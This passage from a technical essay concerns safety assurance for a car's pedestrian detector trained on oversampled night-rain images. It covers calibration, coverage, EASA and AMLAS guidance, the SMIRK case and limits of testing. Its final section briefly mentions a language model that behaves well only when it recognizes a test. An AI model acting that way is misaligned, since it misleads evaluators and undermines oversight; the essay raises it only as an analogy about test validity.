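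Suppose the team raises night rain from 1% to 4.5% of the training images, the share that minimized average errors in the earlier calculation. The second premise becomes false for the training set but stays true for the test set. The conclusion about errors in use still follows, because the inference from test results to errors in use doesn't depend on how the team trained the detector.

### What the team loses

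Matched sampling collects conditions that nobody thought to list. If steam from a street vent obscures the road in one image in 10,000, a matched sample of 100,000 independent images will contain about ten such images, and the chance that it contains none is about 0.005%. Any condition that makes up at least 3/n of use has at least a 95% chance of appearing among n independent images. A team that fills its training set from a list of categories has no such assurance about conditions missing from the list.

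The loss is small if the team keeps a matched core. In the 4.5% plan, 95,500 images still show other conditions. If the team drew them at random from ordinary driving, they will probably include any condition that makes up more than about 0.003% of that driving. If the team recorded all the added night-rain images in one city over two weeks in November, only the thousand original images are a random sample of night rain, so an unlisted condition has to make up about 0.3% of night rain before the team can expect to have an example of it. Both thresholds are higher in practice because frames from the same drive are not independent.

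The team also loses calibration. A detector trained on data that matches the conditions of use learns probabilities that suit those conditions, although large networks' probabilities are often overconfident. After balancing or oversampling, the team can no longer assume that the probabilities are right even on average.

When a model is trained outside its operating conditions, its training error also no longer gives a valid bound on its error in use, but for a large neural network that bound was already too loose to support a safety claim. EASA still asks developers to provide "quantifiable" generalisation bounds and verify them on the test data. A team with skewed training data should therefore rely on a bound from testing and explain why.

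Training on data from outside the ODD can also make the monitor that rejects unfamiliar inputs less reliable. When the training data matches the ODD, being similar to the training set means roughly the same as being similar to ordinary use. If the training set contains snow, generated streets and half-erased pedestrians, an input can resemble it and still lie outside the ODD. The team then needs a separate reference set for the monitor, containing only real images from inside the ODD.

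### Eight claims to add

The following claims replace what the matched training data used to provide. The figures in the right-hand column are illustrative, and a real team would have to derive its own from its safety analysis.

| Claim | Form for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| The team has recorded and justified every departure | Night rain makes up 4.5% of training images and 1% of use, because a detector trained on matched data missed 20% of pedestrians there |
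| Labels remain right | In each condition group, fewer than 1% of altered or generated images have a wrong label |
| The data cover all condition groups | Each permitted pairing of light, rain, road type and pedestrian distance appears in training and in at least 300 separate test scenes |
| Ordinary performance stays within a set limit | Outside night rain, the miss rate is at most 0.5 percentage points higher than with matched training |
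| Outputs are recalibrated | Of the regions with a stated probability of about 2%, between 1% and 3% contain a pedestrian |
| Artificial data are valid for their purpose | Adding the generated images cuts the miss rate on 300 reserved real images by at least five points |
| The profile has a stated uncertainty | Night rain makes up about 1% of use, and no more than 3% in any city where the company sells the car |
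| The team monitors use for change | The company reviews the share of night rain and the detector's errors every month, with limits that trigger a new assessment |

**Records.** The evidence is a log that gives the source of each image, the number of images in each condition group before and after the change, every transformation with its range, and the training runs that led the team to choose 4.5%. EASA wants developers to be able to trace each data set to its source and reproduce every operation on it. It also expects them to tell the people who assess the safety of the whole system about "derived" requirements, which arise during development and don't come from the system's original requirements. A target of 4.5% night rain would probably count as one. The main weakness of a log is that it contains only the changes that the team noticed, which may not include the dark coats and street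 lamps in the November recordings. To look for such differences, the team can train a classifier to tell the original night-rain images from the added ones, then examine the images it separates most clearly.

To check the labels, annotators who have not seen the originals can label a random sample from each group. However, as in testing, they may overlook the same dark figures as the detector. Staged scenes avoid this problem because the team knows where each person stood. On ordinary roads, lidar can confirm some of the labels.

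**Coverage.** EASA suggests dividing the ODD into cells, one for each combination of parameter ranges, and counting the examples in each. This quickly becomes impractical. Eight parameters with five ranges each give 390,625 cells, so 100,000 images would leave at least 74% of them empty. Checking two parameters at a time is manageable, since there are 28 pairs with 25 cells each and the average cell contains 4,000 images. But it doesn't show whether the data covers dangers that need three conditions at once. More seriously, the ODD may lack a parameter altogether, like air temperature in the takeoff example. EASA observes that nobody can codify all possible backgrounds in images. Counting cells can't find a missing parameter, which is another reason to keep a matched core.

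To check ordinary performance, the team trains a second detector on matched data and compares the two on the same ordinary drives. With 9,900 pedestrians in each of two independent tests, chance differences reach about 0.4 points, so the measured increase must be below 0.1 points before the team can claim that the true increase is below 0.5. Running both detectors on the same images usually narrows this margin. A critic can reply that the average hides a small group, such as cyclists at dusk, on which the detector became much worse. Checking more groups helps but also produces false alarms. If the team runs independent checks on 20 groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that performance will seem worse on at least one group when it is worse on none.

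To check calibration, the team groups image regions from a matched data set by the probability that the detector outputs, then counts how many in each group contain a pedestrian. For a true rate of 2%, 5,000 independent regions give a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points, which is precise enough for the claim in the table. The main objection is that errors in different conditions can cancel out. A detector that outputs 2% may be right on average while the true rate is 1.9% in dry weather and 12% in night rain. The team should therefore check night rain separately, and should use different images for refitting the probabilities and for checking them.

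The evidence needed to validate artificial data depends on how the team uses it. For training, the generated images need only improve the detector's performance on real ones. If the team also wants to use simulated scenes as test evidence, it has to show that the detector fails in simulation when it would fail in reality. It could do this by rebuilding 50 real scenes in the simulator and comparing the results scene by scene. Even the claim about training is difficult to establish with 300 reserved images. At a miss rate of around 10%, a fall of five percentage points is only about twice the standard error if the two detectors' errors are unrelated. The strongest objection to requiring these checks is that developers usually simulate events they can't film, so the real images needed for comparison don't exist. A team that generates images of children running into the road can stage a few scenes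 with dummies, and should then limit its claim to what those scenes support.

**The operational profile.** If ten of 1,000 randomly chosen drives include night rain, the true share of drives that do could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Differences between cities and between years add to this uncertainty, so the example uses an upper limit of 3%. The car may also change how people drive. Owners who trust its emergency braking may go out on wet nights when they would once have stayed at home, and logs from older cars will not show this, however many drives are sampled.

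**Monitoring.** EASA's 2024 paper calls for monitoring of both performance and the ODD, and for recorded data that investigators can use after an accident. For the detector, useful signals include the share of driving in each condition, the number of inputs the monitor rejects, and cases where radar finds an object the camera missed. The objection is that monitoring detects a change only after it has exposed people to the risk. Unlabelled images also can't show that the right answers have changed. The company therefore has to regularly label a sample and decide in advance what it will do if a measurement exceeds a limit, such as disabling a function at night until it has tested an update.

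The argument still needs a side claim that these eight claims are together sufficient. A reviewer might accept all eight but point out that the team chose the emergency-braking threshold using an older version of the detector. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest building a counter-case, which tries to refute the claim under consideration. Someone outside the development team is probably better placed to write it.

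### The "right distribution" in aviation guidance

EASA's 2024 concept paper is unusually detailed about data, but it is difficult to apply to a deliberate mismatch. EASA asks developers to attend to completeness and representativeness in the training, validation and test sets. It describes representative data as "uniformly (according to the right distribution) and independently sampled from the input space", but doesn't define the "right" distribution.

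The right distribution is most naturally read as the operational profile, particularly since EASA's definition of an ODD includes the distribution of each parameter. On that reading, the detector's training data would fail a chi-square test, one of the methods EASA lists, which compares the observed number of images in each group with the expected number. For 4,500 night-rain images where the profile predicts 1,000, the statistic is about 12,400, and any value above 3.84 indicates a mismatch at the usual 5% level. With 100,000 images, the test is so sensitive that even a night-rain share of 1.1%, rather than the predicted 1%, would give a value of about 10.

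Other parts of the same paper allow or encourage training data that departs from the operating profile. Where data are incomplete or unrepresentative, EASA accepts augmentation by rotating, flipping or cropping images, as well as synthetic data from models, digital twins or virtual sensors. It mentions adding "adversarial" inputs to the training data to make a model more robust, although such inputs are by design unlike ordinary ones. One check it suggests for completeness is to plot the data in two or three dimensions and see whether the points fill the plot evenly. Where they form a cluster, the developer should thin it out or add examples elsewhere. A data set that matched the profile and was 99% ordinary driving would form such a cluster, so a developer who followed this advice would move the data away from the profile.

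Filling a gap in the training data is different in principle from creating a mismatch. If the profile calls for 1,000 images of night rain and the team has only 200, adding 800 brings the data closer to the conditions of use, but adding another 3,500 after that makes night rain over-represented. The paper gives no rule for creating such a mismatch. *Machine Learning Application Approval*, the research that EASA commissioned, lists more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness, and found no method that could isolate any of them. It concludes that all the methods it tested "remain fuzzy" and require expert analysis. EASA's slides on the project call the balance between representativeness and diversity "a delicate task".

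The formal objective requires the data to satisfy the quality requirements that the developer has set, and the definition of representativeness appears in a list of anticipated ways to show this. A team could therefore specify a target distribution with 4.5% night rain for the training set, justify it, and test the data against it. The test set would keep the operational profile, or depart from it in a known way that the team corrects by weighting. It is uncertain whether EASA would accept this, so the team should ask before collecting the data. EASA warns against choosing a verification method after seeing the results, and the same caution applies to choosing the target.

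EASA is stricter about where test data come from. The test set should ideally consist of real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at or beyond an aircraft's flight limits. The exception is a surrogate model, which imitates a slower calculation and may be tested entirely on data from that calculation. In less critical applications, EASA might also tolerate some overlap between training and test data.

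### Where the rules stand in December 2026

None of the aviation rules are final. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

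Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that training, validation and test data must "accurately represent the conditions under which the system will operate". This wording can be read as allowing oversampling, since a training set with 4.5% night rain does represent night rain, though not how often it occurs. But a regulator could just as well read it as requiring each condition to appear as often in the data as it does in operation. The proposal also rules out learning during operation, so a team that finds a new weak spot has to retrain the model and release it through a controlled update.

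EASA (2026) published a proposed third version of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation. Comments closed on 12 August. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask how a developer selected and labelled its data and whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions.

The industry standard for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European working group's page, lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and lists the supporting information and use cases for mid-2027.

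The most relevant document for cars is ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, on the safety of AI in road vehicles. It covers assurance arguments and data sets, from a data set's requirements through to its maintenance. As a publicly available specification, it has a lower status than a full international standard. A proposal for guidance on assessing data sets is at an earlier stage at the United Nations, where governments negotiate vehicle regulations. *Guidance proposal for AI Dataset Assessment for Automated Driving Systems* (September 2025), from WMG, a research department at the University of Warwick, is not binding.

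Article 10 of the AI Act requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems to have appropriate statistical properties and to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Developers may meet these requirements with a combination of data sets, which seems to allow a skewed training set alongside a matched test set. The article doesn't apply directly to aircraft or cars, but the EU has to take its requirements into account when it writes rules for those sectors, which is why EASA is working on its own rules. The Act is still changing, and THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026) reports that new rules apply from 2 December 2026, so a developer should check the current text and dates.

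### The York method

A team that wants a ready-made structure can use AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at the University of York published in 2021. Its six stages are defining the scope, setting safety requirements for the learned component, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and has a template for the matching part of the argument. If a later stage reveals a problem, the team revises the earlier ones.

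In the data stage, the team writes requirements under four headings. Data are relevant if they fit the intended operating domain, which images from another country's roads may not. The data are complete if they cover the domain's important dimensions, such as lighting, weather and the distance of pedestrians. They are balanced if the numbers of examples in different classes and groups suit the task. They are accurate if the measurements and labels are right. The team must also justify the requirements and log how it obtained the data.

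AMLAS's balance criterion is easier to reconcile with a deliberate mismatch than EASA's "right distribution". The team chooses and defends the proportions, so 4.5% night rain can satisfy the criterion if there is a good reason for the figure. But almost any proportions can satisfy it if the reason sounds plausible, and the evidence from clinical models showed how easily "balanced" data can damage a model's predicted probabilities. A reviewer should therefore ask for the experiment that led to the chosen share, and for results at other shares.

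AMLAS also separates the data developers use to test the model during development from the final verification data, which they should not see beforehand. This protects the verification results, which become the most important evidence once the training data no longer match the conditions of use. AMLAS covers only the learned component within a given system, so the team still needs a separate argument that the whole car is safe.

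### A complete case: SMIRK

Published assurance cases for learned components are rare because companies usually keep them confidential. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg and colleagues published a complete one for SMIRK, an experimental emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. They followed AMLAS and released the software and the safety case.

SMIRK runs in a commercial driving simulator. When its radar detects an object on a collision course, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second learned component, which the team calls a safety cage, rejects images that differ too much from the training data. The system brakes only if the network finds a pedestrian and the safety cage accepts the image. The simulator generated and automatically labelled the images for both training and testing. The ODD is deliberately small, covering a straight rural road in clear daylight.

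SMIRK's detector trained only on rendered images, and because SMIRK also operates in the simulator, those are what its camera will record. The claim that artificial data are valid for their purpose is therefore true almost by definition here, though it is difficult to support for a real car. The case is a good example of how to organize the evidence, but it is weak evidence that a detector trained on simulated data is safe on a road.

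To use SMIRK in a real car, a developer would have to show that the detector finds real people as well as rendered ones. Real clothing, lenses and road surfaces vary in ways the simulator may leave out. The safety cage would also need new evidence, because it learned from rendered images and might reject nearly every real photograph. The car would then almost never brake for pedestrians. If the developer loosened the cage to prevent this, it might no longer reject the inputs it is meant to reject.

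The operational profile would also be missing. A demonstrator in a simulator has no customers, so there is no record of how often people cross the road at each distance, speed and angle. Without those frequencies, a developer can calculate an average error over the simulated scenes but can't convert it into an expected number of collisions per million miles. The case also doesn't cover darkness, rain, crowds or city streets. A developer could reuse the case's structure for the night-rain detector, but would have to collect nearly all the evidence again.

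### Do the training data matter if the test is good?

One could object that most of this work is unnecessary because road users encounter only the finished detector. If an independent test on real, representative drives shows that the detector is good enough, it shouldn't matter whether the team trained it on photographs, cartoons or random noise. This is correct as a statistical argument, and it is a useful defence against reviewers who reject a well-tested model simply because its training data look strange.

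The usual argument is that testing can't demonstrate failure rates as low as safety requires. Aviation engineers often work to a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Such a claim therefore needs support from something other than testing, traditionally evidence about how the developers built the system.

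A simple calculation shows how much that evidence can contribute. Suppose a reviewer has studied the training data and is 90% sure that the detector is free of a particular serious fault. In the remaining 10% of cases, the fault may cause failures at any rate. The detector then passes n independent trials that match use. The probability that its failure rate is above q is at most about

0.1·e^(−nq) / (0.9 + 0.1·e^(−nq)).

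After 10,000 trials, the reviewer can be 95% sure that the rate is below 0.0075%. With the test results alone, the limit would be 0.030%. The evidence that initially made the reviewer 90% sure has therefore lowered the limit by a factor of four, which is useful but far less than the reduction needed to get from one in ten thousand to one in a billion. Going further would require much greater initial confidence, and the claim would then rest almost entirely on the reviewer's opinion of the training data. There is no established method for deriving a figure such as 90% from a data log.

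The calculation also applies only to faults that might be completely absent. It doesn't cover the errors of a detector that made 275 of them in a test, because nobody can be 90% sure that such a detector makes none. A very low failure rate for the car therefore has to come mainly from its other parts, such as radar that finds the pedestrians the camera misses.

Overall test scores can hide how much training data matter here. Suppose that in night rain the camera misses 10% of pedestrians and the radar 5%, and that elsewhere they miss 0.5% and 0.1%. Night rain accounts for 1% of pedestrians, and within each condition the two sensors fail independently. Multiplying their average miss rates gives an estimate that both miss about 0.9 pedestrians in 100,000. The true figure is 5.5, because both sensors perform worse in night rain. Over 90% of these double failures happen there. If extra training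 images cut the camera's miss rate in night rain to 5%, total double failures fall by about 45%, although the camera's average miss rate improves by only 0.05 percentage points.

Knowing the training data can also expose a flaw in the test. If every night-rain image in the training and test sets came from streets with the same make of lamp, the detector may have learned to rely on that light, and it would score as well as if it had learned to recognize people. A language model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test creates a similar problem. In both cases, a larger test of the same kind would make the result more precise but no more trustworthy. A reviewer who reads the data log can ask for 200 scenes under different lamps, which may reveal more than another 10,000 images from the original streets.
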